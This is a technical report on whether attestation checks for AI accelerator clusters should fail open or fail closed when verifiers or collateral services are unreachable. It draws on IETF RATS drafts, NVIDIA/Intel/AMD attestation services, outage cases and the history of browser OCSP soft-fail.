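# Fail-Open and Fail-Closed Policies When Attestation Cannot Be Verified

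## What does it mean for an attestation check to fail open or fail closed?

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to an outside party what hardware it has and what software it runs. The computer measures its own firmware and configuration, signs the measurements with a key held in protected hardware, and sends them to someone who can check them. A bank might use attestation to refuse transactions with tampered machines. A company that owns a machine-learning model might withhold the model's decryption key until the device requesting it passes attestation.

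The proof is useful only if somebody checks it, and the check usually depends on remote services that sometimes go down. Any system that relies on attestation therefore needs a rule for when a check returns no answer. The system fails open if it carries on as if the check had passed, and fails closed if it refuses as if the check had failed.

Suppose a company operates a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the chips that train and run large AI models, and the law requires it to attest them to a regulator. The operator wants the chips busy at all hours, and the regulator wants to know that they run only what the rules allow. These aims conflict when the checking service goes down.

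### One attestation, step by step

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in January 2023 as RFC 9334. The attester is the device that has to prove something about itself. The verifier checks the proof and issues a result. The relying party acts on the result, for example by releasing a key or admitting a machine to a network. In the cluster, each accelerator is an attester and the regulator runs the verifier. The relying party is whatever decides whether an accelerator may work, which could be the operator's job scheduler or a key server controlled by the regulator.

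An attestation typically begins when the verifier sends the accelerator a nonce, a random number the accelerator could not have predicted. A protected component of the accelerator collects measurements, mostly cryptographic hashes of the code the chip has loaded. These measurements accumulate as the device starts, with code in read-only memory measuring the next piece of software before launching it, and that piece measuring the one after it. The protected component then signs the measurements and the nonce together, and the signed bundle is the evidence.

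When the verifier receives the evidence, it checks the signature, usually by following certificates back to the manufacturer, and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. It then compares the measurements with expected values, which also tend to come from the manufacturer. These checks require collateral: the certificates, the expected measurements, and revocation data showing whether anyone has withdrawn trust from a certificate or key. A working verifier may be unable to finish a check because it cannot fetch its collateral. NVIDIA, for instance, offers separate services for attestation, reference measurements and certificate status.

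Last, the verifier signs a result stating its conclusions about the device, and the relying party compares that result with its own policy to decide what to do. That policy determines whether the check fails open or closed, so whoever configures the relying party controls the choice. If the relying party is the operator's own scheduler, a regulator can require it to fail closed but still depends on the operator to comply.

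The nonce lets the verifier check that evidence is fresh. Without it, an operator could record good evidence on Monday, change the firmware on Tuesday and replay the recording on Wednesday. Birkholz and colleagues describe two other ways to date evidence. A device with a trustworthy clock can sign a timestamp, although many protected environments have no clock. Alternatively, a separate distributor can send out identifiers at intervals, each marking a period of time, and the device includes the latest one in its evidence. All three methods only limit how old the verifier's information can be, since a device may change state immediately after it signs.

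### Asking each time or carrying a dated result

RFC 9334 describes two ways to get the result to the relying party, and an outage affects them differently. In the background-check model, the device sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the reply. In the passport model, the device obtains a signed result from the verifier in advance and presents it to relying parties as needed.

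A background check needs a working verifier at the time of every decision. If each of the 100,000 accelerators undergoes one check an hour, the verifier handles about 28 a second, and a ten-minute outage leaves nearly 17,000 checks unanswered. The IETF working draft *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) lists further drawbacks: the verifier may have to answer many queries about the same evidence, the relying party may see evidence that the device's owner considers private, and every interaction must wait for the verifier's reply.

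With passports, an outage takes effect gradually. If each result is good for 24 hours and the accelerators renew at evenly spread times, a six-hour outage leaves about 25,000 of them with lapsed results, while the other 75,000 can still show valid ones. But a valid passport can be out of date, because one issued in the morning doesn't reflect a change someone made to the firmware at noon. *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) proposes a message format in which the time of issue is mandatory but the expiry time is optional. If a verifier leaves out the expiry time, the relying party has to decide how old is too old.

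Voit and colleagues also describe a combination of the two models. The device stores the verifier's result. When a relying party challenges the device with a new nonce, the device signs the nonce together with the stored result and any new evidence. The relying party can then work out how long ago the verifier appraised the device. If that time is long or uncertain, the draft recommends treating the device as if the verifier had made no claims about it.

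### Passed, failed and no answer

An attestation check can pass, fail, or end without an answer. Birkholz and colleagues list three ways the passport process can go wrong: the verifier may reject the evidence, the verifier's result may not satisfy the relying party's policy, or the verifier may be unreachable. Both kinds of rejection are findings about the device, whereas an unreachable verifier leaves the check without an answer.

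A missing result therefore needs its own rule. An accelerator with altered firmware should fail every check, and the remedy is to isolate and repair it. An outage affects sound and altered machines alike, perhaps all 100,000 within the hour, and repairing the accelerators won't end it. A relying party that treats a missing result as a failure may quarantine a healthy cluster, while one that treats it as a pass lets through any altered machines. The missing result may also be deliberate, and a regulator may be unable to tell a broken cable from an operator that has stopped sending evidence.

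The current IETF drafts distinguish a faulty verifier from a bad device. Voit and colleagues divide an appraisal into eight aspects, such as the device's hardware, its configuration and the programs in its memory, and the verifier can assign each a whole number from −128 to 127. The numbers fall into four tiers.

| Tier | Values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 0, 1 | The verifier makes no claim: it malfunctioned (−1), the evidence was insufficient (0), or the evidence had elements it could not evaluate (1) |
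| Affirming | 2 to 31, −2 to −32 | The verifier vouches for this aspect |
| Warning | 32 to 95, −33 to −96 | The verifier has found a reason for caution |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127, −97 to −128 | The verifier holds the device to be untrustworthy in this respect |

A verifier that malfunctions during an appraisal can report −1 without counting it against the device. If the evidence's signature is invalid, the verifier reports 99, which does count against the device.

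The draft lets a verifier use −1 only when no value from the other tiers applies, and even then does not require it. In the format of Fossati and colleagues, a device's overall status shows only the tier, so a relying party needs the detailed list of values to tell a malfunction from insufficient evidence. The larger gap is that a verifier must still be able to sign and send a message to report −1. If it has lost power or its network connection, it sends nothing, and the relying party has to infer the outage from a timeout.

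A separate code does not guarantee separate treatment either. Under the procedure that Voit and colleagues suggest, the relying party deals with a device only if every mandatory claim is affirming, so a −1 on a mandatory claim keeps the device out just as a 96 would. Similarly, in RFC 9334, Birkholz and colleagues have the relying party start by assuming that the device does not comply, and grant access only once a satisfactory result arrives. Read literally, that is a fail-closed rule for access, though an owner can still configure something else.

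### Failing open and failing closed

Security engineers tend to regard failing open as a defect. MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, covers products that respond to an error by falling back to a less secure state than other available options. MITRE attributes this to a desire to "fail functional", which means keeping things working and limiting administration and support costs. That desire is reasonable when the check protects something minor and an interruption would be expensive.

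Kubernetes, a widely used system for running workloads on clusters, makes this choice a setting. It can consult an outside service before it accepts a request to create or change a workload. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* documentation, an administrator chooses what happens if that service returns an error or takes too long (by default, more than 10 seconds). "Ignore" lets the request through, and "Fail", the default, rejects it. Kubernetes also counts rejections caused by these errors separately from rejections the service decided on, so an administrator can tell an outage from a run of bad requests.

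Web browsers face the same choice when they cannot find out whether a certificate is still good. In that setting, failing open is usually called soft-fail and failing closed is called hard-fail, but the terms have not always been used consistently. In a mailing-list discussion of the IETF's *Taxonomy of Browser Behaviors* (2014), Wayne Thayer described soft fail as receiving no response and proceeding as if a "good" one had arrived, with no sign to the user. He used "hard fail" for a case that another participant had labelled "soft fail". The use of "fail safe" is even less consistent. MITRE uses it as the opposite of failing open, whereas in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, a system that fails safe prevents damage but may still suffer a security compromise.

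If the check fails closed, accelerators can work only while the verifier is up, so the cluster can never be available for more of the year than the verifier is. A verifier that is up 99.9 per cent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. Across 100,000 accelerators, that is about 876,000 lost accelerator-hours, before counting the time needed to restart work. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Verifier Governance* (2025), guidance from an industry group, warns that an outage can bring down dependent services with catastrophic results. It advises making a verifier more available than the applications that depend on it by running several copies in separate regions, but leaves the availability target to the customer.

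### Admitting a machine and letting it continue

So far "refuse" has covered two decisions. Admission is whether to let a machine start receiving work, and continuation is whether to let one that is already working carry on. A relying party can set a different default for each.

Halting a running accelerator can do much more damage than refusing to admit a new one. An accelerator that is refused admission sits idle until the verifier returns. But a large training run spreads a single computation over thousands of chips working in step, so stopping a few may stall them all, and the operator loses whatever the run has computed since it last saved its state. The relying party also may know nothing about a new machine, while a running machine has normally passed an earlier check, and the only doubt is whether it has changed since.

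These differences favour a stricter default for admission than for continuation. The Kubernetes setting has roughly that effect, since it applies to requests and not to workloads that are already running. Continuation rules can also be strict, however. Birkholz and colleagues describe a watchdog, a timer in protected hardware that forces a device to reboot unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results. It is meant to defeat malware that blocks reboots to hold a fleet of machines to ransom. A long verifier outage would also force healthy machines to reboot, which may be tolerable for an office computer but would wreck a training run.

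The two decisions also affect each other over time, because a running machine that crashes and restarts may need to be admitted again. Where trust depends on a live connection, Voit and colleagues propose that a reboot that breaks the connection should clear every claim about the device, which must then establish itself again. Suppose one accelerator in 200 restarts on a given day, and the regulator fails closed on admission and open on continuation. The cluster then loses 500 accelerators on the first day of an outage and about 1,500 by the end of the third, or 1.5 per cent of the total. An operator could tolerate that loss for a while, but the regulator would have had no fresh evidence about the other 98,500 for three days. Permissions that expire unless renewed can limit that period.

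A check that fails open lets an operator cheat the regulator by running forbidden work for as long as the checks go unanswered. If the check fails closed instead, a fault in a service that the operator does not control can idle the whole cluster.

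## Which services does checking a GPU depend on, and what happens when one does not answer?

How often such a fault occurs depends on how many services a check needs. A verifier may need data from four remote services to check one of the cluster's servers, which has eight NVIDIA GPUs and an Intel or AMD processor. NVIDIA runs three of the services, and the processor's manufacturer runs the fourth.

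### The services behind one server

The server in this example runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates so that even the hardware's owner cannot read it. The GPUs run in a matching confidential mode. Intel's guide to GPU attestation (2026) explains that a GPU depends on the confidential virtual machine to establish trust in the GPU and to manage the encrypted channel between them, so the GPU is not a complete protected environment by itself. Anyone who relies on the GPU must therefore trust the processor too, so a full check covers both.

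The verifier for a GPU can be NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). NVIDIA's *Introduction* to NRAS describes a cloud service that compares a GPU's evidence with trusted reference values and issues a signed token. NRAS relies on two other NVIDIA services. One supplies reference integrity manifests, which are signed files that each list the measurements expected from a particular driver or firmware version. The other uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to report whether a certificate's status is "good", "revoked" or "unknown", according to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*. In a sample token that Intel publishes, each GPU has three certificate chains that need this check, one each for the GPU's own report, the driver manifest and the firmware manifest.

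The processor's collateral comes from a separate service. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* guide, its Provisioning Certification Service provides the certificate for each platform's signing key, data on which firmware and security components are up to date, and revocation lists. AMD's equivalent is its Key Distribution Service. The IETF wiki page *AMD Key Distribution Service* describes three things a verifier can fetch there: a certificate for one physical chip running one set of firmware, the chain of certificates above it, and a revocation list for the product line.

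| Service | How long a stored copy lasts | With no answer and no valid copy |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA remote attestation (NRAS) | Each new check needs a new reply | No token for the GPU |
| NVIDIA reference manifests | NVIDIA sets no caching period; the signing certificates in Intel's sample run to late 2027 | The verifier has nothing to compare the measurements with and returns an error |
| NVIDIA OCSP | 24 hours in NVIDIA's sample response | The verifier cannot rule out revocation and returns an error |
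| Intel certificate service | 30 days from download | The verifier lacks current data for checking the processor |
| AMD certificate service | Seven years for a sample chip certificate; much less for the revocation list | Depends on the verifier's settings |

### How long stored copies can cover an outage

A verifier that caches its collateral can keep working when a supplier is down. Intel's terms of service do not allow production systems to request collateral at the moment they need it, so each site has to run a cache. The cached copies expire 30 days after download. When an outage begins, a site that refreshes them daily has at least 29 days before they expire, while a site that refreshes them only on expiry could have just minutes.

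The cache helps less with a machine that is new or has changed. Intel requires each platform to register on its first boot, after a processor is added or swapped, and after some firmware security updates. A site can register without a direct connection, but someone has to carry the data to a machine that can reach Intel. AMD's chip certificates have a similar limit. The sample on the IETF wiki is valid from April 2025 to April 2032, but it covers one combination of chip and firmware, so new firmware needs a new certificate. Even for a server with no internet connection, someone has to fetch the certificate from AMD. *Provisioning attestation certificates for offline verification*, documentation from the confidential-computing software company Anjuna, describes downloading it on a connected machine and copying it across. An outage at Intel or AMD is therefore most likely to delay servers that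 are new or have just come back from repair or an update.

NVIDIA's revocation answers last for a much shorter time. The example in its documentation was signed at 05:56 on 11 September 2024 and lists its next update as 05:56 the next day. This is one example, not a published rule, but software that respects such a date will treat the answer as expired after a day. NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* documentation describes a cache that keeps each response for a user-chosen period or until the response's next update, whichever comes first, so a site can shorten the 24 hours but not extend them.

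A relying party can also refuse stored answers. A verifier may include a nonce in its OCSP query, and NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* reference lists a token field that records whether the response contained a matching nonce. Requiring a match guards against replays of an old "good" answer, but every check then needs the OCSP service to be up.

IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* wiki page notes that NVIDIA's server sends no caching instructions with the reference manifests, so whoever writes the client software decides how to cache them. The measurements for a given driver version should not change, so an old copy does little harm unless NVIDIA withdraws that version. But the certificates that sign the manifests do expire. In Intel's sample token, the certificate for the firmware manifest expires on 17 October 2027 and the one for the driver manifest on 8 December 2027. Unless NVIDIA had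 signed the firmware manifest again, a GPU that still had that firmware on 18 October would fail attestation even if every service were running normally. NVIDIA advises moving to a newer version when a manifest expires, so operators have to plan these updates before the expiry date.

### Moving the verifier onto the premises

As alternatives to its cloud verifier, NVIDIA offers a local verifier and Trust Outpost, a version that large customers run on their own premises. NVIDIA's *Integration Options* page rates network dependence as high for remote attestation, medium for the local verifier and low for Trust Outpost.

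The local verifier compares the measurements on the customer's own machine, but NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* page still includes the manifest and OCSP cloud services among its components. A server with no internet connection can therefore get stuck on the revocation query. Intel's verifier has a local option that replaces the call to NRAS, but it also needs NVIDIA's manifests and certificate status. The *Integration Options* page nonetheless lists "zero network dependencies after setup" as a benefit of local attestation, which can be true only of a site that has stored the manifests and can do without current revocation answers.

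Trust Outpost goes further by storing both the manifests and the OCSP data on site. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* page recommends it for large deployments and isolated networks, and states that customers must first reach an agreement with NVIDIA. The page does not give a lifetime for the stored OCSP data. If those responses also last 24 hours, an outpost that loses contact with NVIDIA would run out of valid revocation data within a day. The operator of an isolated cluster would then need either longer-lived responses or a routine for bringing in new ones.

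### What the software does when a service is down

Intel runs a cloud verifier called Intel Trust Authority, which checks the processor's evidence itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to NRAS. If NRAS is slow or unavailable, Intel Trust Authority returns an error and issues no token, even if the processor's evidence was sound. The nonce can also expire during a long delay, in which case the client has to start again with a new one. Intel recommends that customers write their software to retry.

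NVIDIA's tools behave in much the same way. They retry after a network error and, if it persists, abandon the check and return an error code, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* for its current and older toolkits. The codes that NRAS returns distinguish an outage from a bad device. In the guide for the Python toolkit, 5001 means that NRAS could not query the OCSP service, 5008 that it could not download a manifest, and 5002 that the OCSP service reported a certificate as revoked. But all of them come with an empty set of claims, so a relying party that only looks for a valid token will treat a revoked GPU and an unreachable OCSP service alike. A regulator who wants different rules for the two must therefore require operators to keep the codes.

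None of these verifiers passes a GPU just because an answer is missing, but whoever acts on the result decides what happens to the GPU. According to NVIDIA's guide to its attestation toolkit, a GPU in confidential mode takes no work until the user or the cluster's control software runs a separate command to set it to "ready". Passing attestation does not do this automatically. A script that waits for a good result before running that command will leave the GPU idle during an outage, and a script that runs it regardless fails open.

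The ready state is a weak safeguard against the operator itself because the command that sets it, as NVIDIA's documentation describes it, takes no proof that attestation succeeded. The ready state prevents the owner of a virtual machine from using an unchecked GPU by accident, but anyone with administrator rights inside that machine could apparently skip the check. NVIDIA requires setting the ready state only in confidential mode, so a GPU in ordinary mode can start work without it.

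Control software also can't easily use the ready state to pause a GPU. NVIDIA (2025) warns in its operations guide that if someone sets the state back to 0 after attestation, the driver fails to load, and the only fix is to reset the entire virtual machine. If the control software rechecked each GPU every hour and withdrew the ready state whenever it received no answer, even a short outage would lead to resets across the cluster, and each virtual machine would have to attest again before resuming work.

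NVIDIA is stricter about releasing keys. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* is part of a 2026 reference architecture for running one company's private model on another company's hardware. The model arrives encrypted, and a key server provides the decryption key only after attestation. The appendix sets out tests for a new deployment, several of which concern missing answers:

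- If collateral is missing or has expired, attestation must fail before the key server releases anything.
- If a GPU is not in confidential mode, then the launch, the attestation or the key release must fail closed.
- If the key server or the hardware that stores its keys is down, the workload must fail closed and give the operator an error it can act on.

NVIDIA also tells the operator what to record for each test, such as the verifier's error and the identifier of the missing collateral. An auditor could later use these records to distinguish outages from rejected devices. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, written for Kubernetes deployments, likewise requires a check with expired collateral to fail closed. It allows a site to reach NVIDIA's collateral either directly or through a local cache, so not every check needs a live connection.

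Secret Network, which offers confidential virtual machines, leaves more to the user in its tool for checking them. Its *Troubleshooting* page says that the tool uses a cache by default when AMD's service is unreachable or rejects requests for exceeding its rate limit. If the user adds the "strict" flag, the same outage produces a verification failure, which Secret Network says is deliberate. The default is safer than simply failing open because the cached data came from AMD, but that data may predate a revocation, and the user may not notice the outage. The tool has no such fallback for the GPU, so even with the same default settings, it reports that the GPU failed when NVIDIA's NRAS times out, which blocks verification.

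Anjuna's key manager fails closed by default when it cannot refresh AMD's revocation list. According to Anjuna's *Attestation verification configuration* page, it trusts a stored list until the list's next-update date or until the list reaches a maximum age, 24 hours by default, whichever comes first. The *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment* guide warns that the default limit falls well before the next-update date, so a site that loses contact with AMD for a day loses attestation while its list is still formally valid. Administrators can raise the limit or rely on AMD's date alone. In an emergency, they can also suspend revocation checking for a limited time, according to the *Troubleshooting* page.

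### Promised availability and actual failures

NVIDIA's service-level agreement (NVIDIA, 2025) sets a target of 99 per cent monthly availability for its attestation service. That allows about seven hours of downtime in a 30-day month. Actual downtime could be higher without missing the target, because NVIDIA does not count gaps shorter than 15 minutes, maintenance (even if unplanned) or denial-of-service attacks. NVIDIA counts the service as available if its health endpoint replies without a server error, which is a less demanding test than completing a check. NVIDIA does not appear to publish the service's actual uptime.

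A customer with a valid claim receives extra subscription time equal to the length of the interruption, rounded up to the hour. The extra time compensates for the lost attestation service but not for GPUs that sat idle without it. The free research version has no availability commitment, and NVIDIA does not permit its use in production.

Each additional service a check depends on makes the check more likely to go unanswered. If a check required live answers from four services, each independently up 99 per cent of the time, all four would be up only about 96 per cent of the time, and checks would go unanswered for roughly 28 hours a month. Caching manifests and processor collateral removes most of this downtime, since an outage then matters only if it lasts longer than the stored copies.

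Caches and local software can fail as well. Phala, which rents out confidential virtual machines, lost attestation on one server for 201 minutes on the night of 29 August 2025. Existing virtual machines on that server could not obtain attestations, and new ones could not launch. Phala's *2025-08-29 prod6 attestation generation failure* (2025) traces the outage to the quote generation service, an Intel component that signs the processor's evidence and has to run on the same physical machine. The service stopped after a network-related failure and logged that there was no certificate data for the platform. After reading the source code, Phala's engineers concluded that the service had sent malformed requests to the certificate cache, which returned a not-found response.

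Phala had no alarm on this component. A customer reported the problem 71 minutes after it began, and the engineers took nearly two more hours to find the cause. Once they restarted the service, attestation was back within about 17 minutes. Phala did not blame an outage at Intel. An outside verifier would have seen only that one server had stopped producing evidence, and would have needed Phala's logs to tell whether the service had failed or the operator had switched attestation off.

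A check can also go unanswered because of rate limits, which a busy site can trigger with its own requests. NVIDIA announced that from 15 August 2025 it would slow down requests to its attestation services that came without an API key, a credential that identifies the customer. NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* describes the keys as optional for now, but Intel warns that customers without one may face throttling and have no guarantee of service from NRAS. Intel also limits requests to its own certificate service. All anonymous users share a single allowance, so one customer's requests can leave none for another. At eight GPUs to a server, the 100,000-accelerator cluster has 12,500 servers. If they all restarted after a power cut, they would send at least 12,500 requests in a short time.

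AMD's service also has rate limits, which is one reason Secret Network's tool keeps a cache. The service has occasionally returned a generic server error for correctly formed requests for chip certificates. A server that already holds its certificate can keep using it during such an error, but a server with new firmware has no usable saved certificate.

Sometimes every service responds but the result is wrong. NVIDIA permanently switches off faulty memory channels in certain Hopper GPUs so that they work normally and do not have to be replaced. This repair changes the GPU's physical measurements, and NVIDIA found that drivers older than version 550.127.05 did not recognise the change as legitimate. Healthy GPUs then failed attestation with the same kind of mismatch error that tampering would cause. NVIDIA told customers to update the driver and, until then, to show its advisory to their security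 teams. A fail-open rule would not have helped, because it applies only when the check returns no answer. A regulator would need a separate way for operators to appeal against a failed result.

### What an old copy can let through

Caching can weaken security because a stored revocation list may be out of date. Academic researchers attacked Intel's attestation and built a program that produced false evidence with a genuine Intel key. Intel responded by updating its revocation lists. In a notice to customers, it asked everyone running a verifier to make sure that their list dated from after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025. A verifier with the new list should reject the program's output, but one with an older list would still accept it. A sample verification tool that came with the program contained a stored list and continued to accept the output.

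Under Intel's 30-day rule, a verifier that downloaded its collateral on the morning of 9 November could have kept using the old revocation list until 9 December without using anything expired. During that month, the cache that protected the site from an Intel outage would also have let forged evidence through. A verifier that refreshed its list every day would have picked up the revocation by 10 November. The validity period therefore limits both how long an outage the cache can cover and how long a revoked key can keep working if nobody refreshes the copy.

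Frequent refreshing avoids much of this trade-off. A site that downloads a new list each day but accepts copies up to 30 days old is normally exposed for about a day, and for longer only when it cannot reach Intel. Anyone holding a revoked key would therefore benefit from keeping the verifier cut off from Intel. If the operator under inspection supplies the revocation list from its own cache, it can put off refreshing for the full 30 days, so a regulator would do better to fetch the list itself.

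### Why a key server can fail closed

The strictest rule in these documents governs the release of a model's key, where a strict rule is appropriate. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the company that owns the model encrypts it and sets the conditions for releasing the key. The operator then starts the approved virtual machine on its own hardware. Once the processor, the GPU and the virtual machine have all passed attestation, the key server confirms the requester's identity and sends the key over a secure channel. The virtual machine can then decrypt the model inside protected memory.

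If any of these steps gets no response, the model stays encrypted and the operator cannot run it. The model's owner therefore does not have to rely on the operator to obey an order to stop. The operator also gains nothing by causing an outage, because it cannot get the key while the checks are down.

A key server that wrongly refuses a sound machine delays the work until the services recover, but one that wrongly releases a key to a compromised machine may let someone copy the model, and the owner cannot take the copy back. The owner should therefore prefer to refuse unless the delay would cause serious harm.

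The refusal also does limited damage because it applies mainly when a workload starts. In NVIDIA's acceptance tests, decryption fails "during boot or startup" when a model owner disables the key. A workload that already has its key and has loaded the model does not need the key server again until it restarts. An outage would therefore delay new launches and restarts but should not interrupt running workloads.

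A regulator of the 100,000-accelerator cluster starts without this advantage. An operator that trains its own model on its own chips already has the data, code and weights, so it needs no key from anyone to continue. Failing closed would depend on the operator's cooperation, unless the chips or their software required something the regulator could withhold.

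## Why did browsers let revocation checks fail open, and what did it cost?

Web browsers had to decide what to do when a check went unanswered long before AI clusters did, and on a far larger scale. Let's Encrypt's *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (2025) reports that this one certificate issuer's OCSP service received about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. When a request got no reply, most browsers treated the certificate as good. This kept websites reachable during outages, but it let an attacker defeat the check by blocking the request.

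### From a stolen key to a missing answer

A website proves its identity with a certificate, in which an issuer states that a cryptographic key belongs to the site's domain name. The matching private key stays on the website's server. Anyone who steals it can pose as the site until the certificate expires, and in the early 2010s certificates typically lasted a year or more. A private key can be exposed through no fault of the site's owner, as happened on many servers in 2014 because of Heartbleed, a bug in a widely used encryption library. Cloudflare, which delivers web traffic for other companies, responded by revoking every certificate it managed, as Sullivan recounts in *High-reliability OCSP stapling and why it matters*.

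Revoking a certificate does not change the copy that a thief holds, so browsers need a way to find out that it has been revoked. Issuers first published lists of revoked certificates, but these grew too long to download while a user waited for a page. OCSP lets a browser ask about one certificate instead. The issuer's server, called a responder, returns a signed reply, which the browser can usually store and reuse for several days.

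Suppose the thief sets up a fake Wi-Fi network in a café after the owner has revoked the certificate. A soft-fail browser goes through these steps:

1. The browser tries to reach the real site, but the thief's server answers, presents the revoked certificate and proves that it holds the private key.
2. The browser checks the issuer's signature and the expiry date, and both are in order.
3. Finding no stored OCSP reply, the browser reads the responder's address from the certificate and sends a query.
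4. The thief's network discards the query, and the browser waits until its time limit runs out.
5. The browser treats the certificate as good and loads the page without a warning.

Peters, in *EV Certificates Make The Web Slow and Unreliable*, simulated a responder that never replied. With an ordinary certificate, Firefox waited two seconds and then loaded the page. It stored the certificate despite the unfinished check, so it did not query the responder again on a second visit. A thief who blocked one query might therefore not have to block the next several. Scott Helme, who scans the web's million most popular sites, put a revoked certificate on his own page so that readers could try blocking the check. A browser that rejects the page will load it once the reader blocks the responder's address.

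### The case for carrying on

Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, tested how browsers handled failed revocation checks for *Revocation doesn't work*, a 2011 post on his blog, ImperialViolet. He routed the browsers through a program that answered every check with a server error. Internet Explorer 8 and Safari gave no sign of trouble, and Firefox only removed a badge that marked certain higher-grade certificates. Chrome on Windows showed a small warning that Langley expected most people to ignore.

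Langley gave his reasons for soft-fail most fully in *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014). Some queries will always get lost on the internet, and under hard-fail each lost query becomes an error page. Login portals are a harder problem. A hotel's Wi-Fi may show guests an encrypted login page while blocking all other traffic, including OCSP. A hard-fail browser would reject the login page because it could not check the page's certificate until the guest had logged in.

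Hard-fail also makes every site depend on its issuer's servers. In 2011, Langley imagined Verisign, then a large issuer, corrupting its revocation database and taking six hours to rebuild it. Much of the encrypted web would be down during that time, and site owners might decide that encryption was not worth the risk. Attackers could cause the same failure by flooding a responder with traffic. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail* thought that few issuers, if any, could withstand the attacks that major websites constantly face.

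Chrome made one exception, treating a failed revocation check as fatal for sites that instruct browsers to use only encrypted connections. Ten days after his 2011 post, Langley announced in *Revocation check failures for HSTS sites* (2011) that Chrome would drop this rule. Several Google services had adopted the setting or were considering it, and Google would not accept that a fault at its certificate issuer could take them down.

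Sullivan adds that if browsers showed a security warning at every outage, people would learn to click through warnings, including the ones that mattered.

### An attacker who can block the check

Langley nonetheless considered soft-fail checks worthless, and in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) he compared them to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. To use a stolen website key, an attacker must intercept the victim's traffic. An attacker who runs a fake Wi-Fi network or works inside an internet provider sees all of that traffic and can discard the OCSP queries in it. A government that controls the cables into a country can do the same.

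The argument is harder to make for a more distant attacker, since traffic to the website and to the OCSP responder may take different routes. In the mailing-list exchange *State of SSL-brokenness* (2012), Langley argued that even a distant network company could often redirect the OCSP traffic to itself by announcing false routes.

Every check delayed the page and revealed to the issuer which site the user was visiting. Because OCSP queries normally travelled unencrypted, anyone along the route could see this too. Langley concluded that Chrome should stop making most of these checks, and by 2014 it had been skipping them for about two years.

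His argument also applies to any check where the party being checked controls the network. An operator that wants to hide something from a regulator can drop messages leaving its own cluster as easily as the thief can drop them in the café.

### Where soft-fail still helps

The argument assumes that whoever presents the revoked certificate can also block the check. Langley himself gave code signing as a case where this is false. Developers sign their programs so that computers can tell who made them, and a criminal with a stolen signing key can email signed malware from anywhere. The victim's computer can still reach the issuer, learn that the certificate has been revoked and refuse to run the program. To defeat even a soft-fail check, the criminal would also have to intercept the victim's network traffic, which is much harder than sending an email.

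A second exception is an attacker close to the website's server, who can intercept visitors' traffic to the site but not their queries to the issuer. In 2011, Langley accepted that revocation would work against such an attacker. By 2014, he had changed his mind for two reasons. The attacker could save a "good" reply from before the revocation and present it until it expired. The attacker could also use control of the site's traffic to pass an issuer's ownership test and obtain a new certificate. Both objections are sound, but they give no reason to prefer one failure rule to the other, because a hard-fail browser would also accept the unexpired reply or the new certificate.

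An attacker who can block revocation checks may also choose not to. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch certificate issuer DigiNotar created a false certificate for Google's domain. According to Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, someone used it for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, nearly all of them in Iran. ITPro's *Iranians the target of DigiNotar hack?* reports that more than 99 per cent of the queries reaching DigiNotar's OCSP servers, which answer revocation checks, came from Iran during the attack. The attacker had evidently not blocked these checks.

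DigiNotar had not yet revoked the certificate, so the attacker did not need to block the queries, and they did not protect those users. If DigiNotar had revoked it sooner, soft-fail browsers would have rejected it until the attacker noticed and started blocking queries. The queries also gave investigators a record of the attack's scale that they would otherwise have lacked.

Stored revocation data can also help, because a browser that received it before an attack can detect the revoked certificate without using the network. The website GRC defended soft-fail on this basis. In *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014), Langley replied that browsers rarely had such data, because each OCSP reply covers only one certificate. Windows would download an issuer's revocation list once it had stored 50 OCSP replies from that issuer, but issuers split their lists into parts, and the part Windows downloaded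 might not cover the site under attack. Langley's reply shows that OCSP was a poor way to collect revocation data in advance, but GRC's principle is sound.

### How often the checks went unanswered

Hard-fail was harder to adopt because some checks were slow or timed out. Langley reported in 2012 that successful checks took a median of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second, so a minority must have been very slow. Mozilla, whose Firefox browser was still checking ordinary certificates, reported in *Improving Revocation* (2015) that successful checks took about 350 milliseconds and that about 15 per cent of checks timed out.

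A year later, *Measuring the Latency and Pervasiveness of TLS Certificate Revocation* (2016) found a median OCSP lookup time of only 20 milliseconds in live traffic at a large research university. By then, most issuers were serving their replies through networks with computers close to users. But the slowest queries can take much longer than the median. Insufficient Coffee's *CRLite* (2020) reports that 9.9 per cent of live OCSP queries timed out in a test version of Firefox over about a month from December 2019. Each time, the user waited a full second and got no revocation data.

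The 2018 study *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?*, by Chung, Lok and colleagues, tested the responders. From 25 April to 4 September 2018, the researchers queried 536 of them every hour about 14,634 certificates, using computers in Oregon, Virginia, São Paulo, Paris, Sydney and Seoul. They counted a request as successful if the server returned the standard HTTP success code, even if the reply later proved unusable.

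In every hour, each of the six locations failed to reach at least one responder. The average failure rate ranged from 2.2 per cent in Virginia to 5.7 per cent in São Paulo. The paper also gives an overall average of 1.7 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with that range. Two responders never answered, and 211 had at least one temporary outage, typically lasting a couple of hours.

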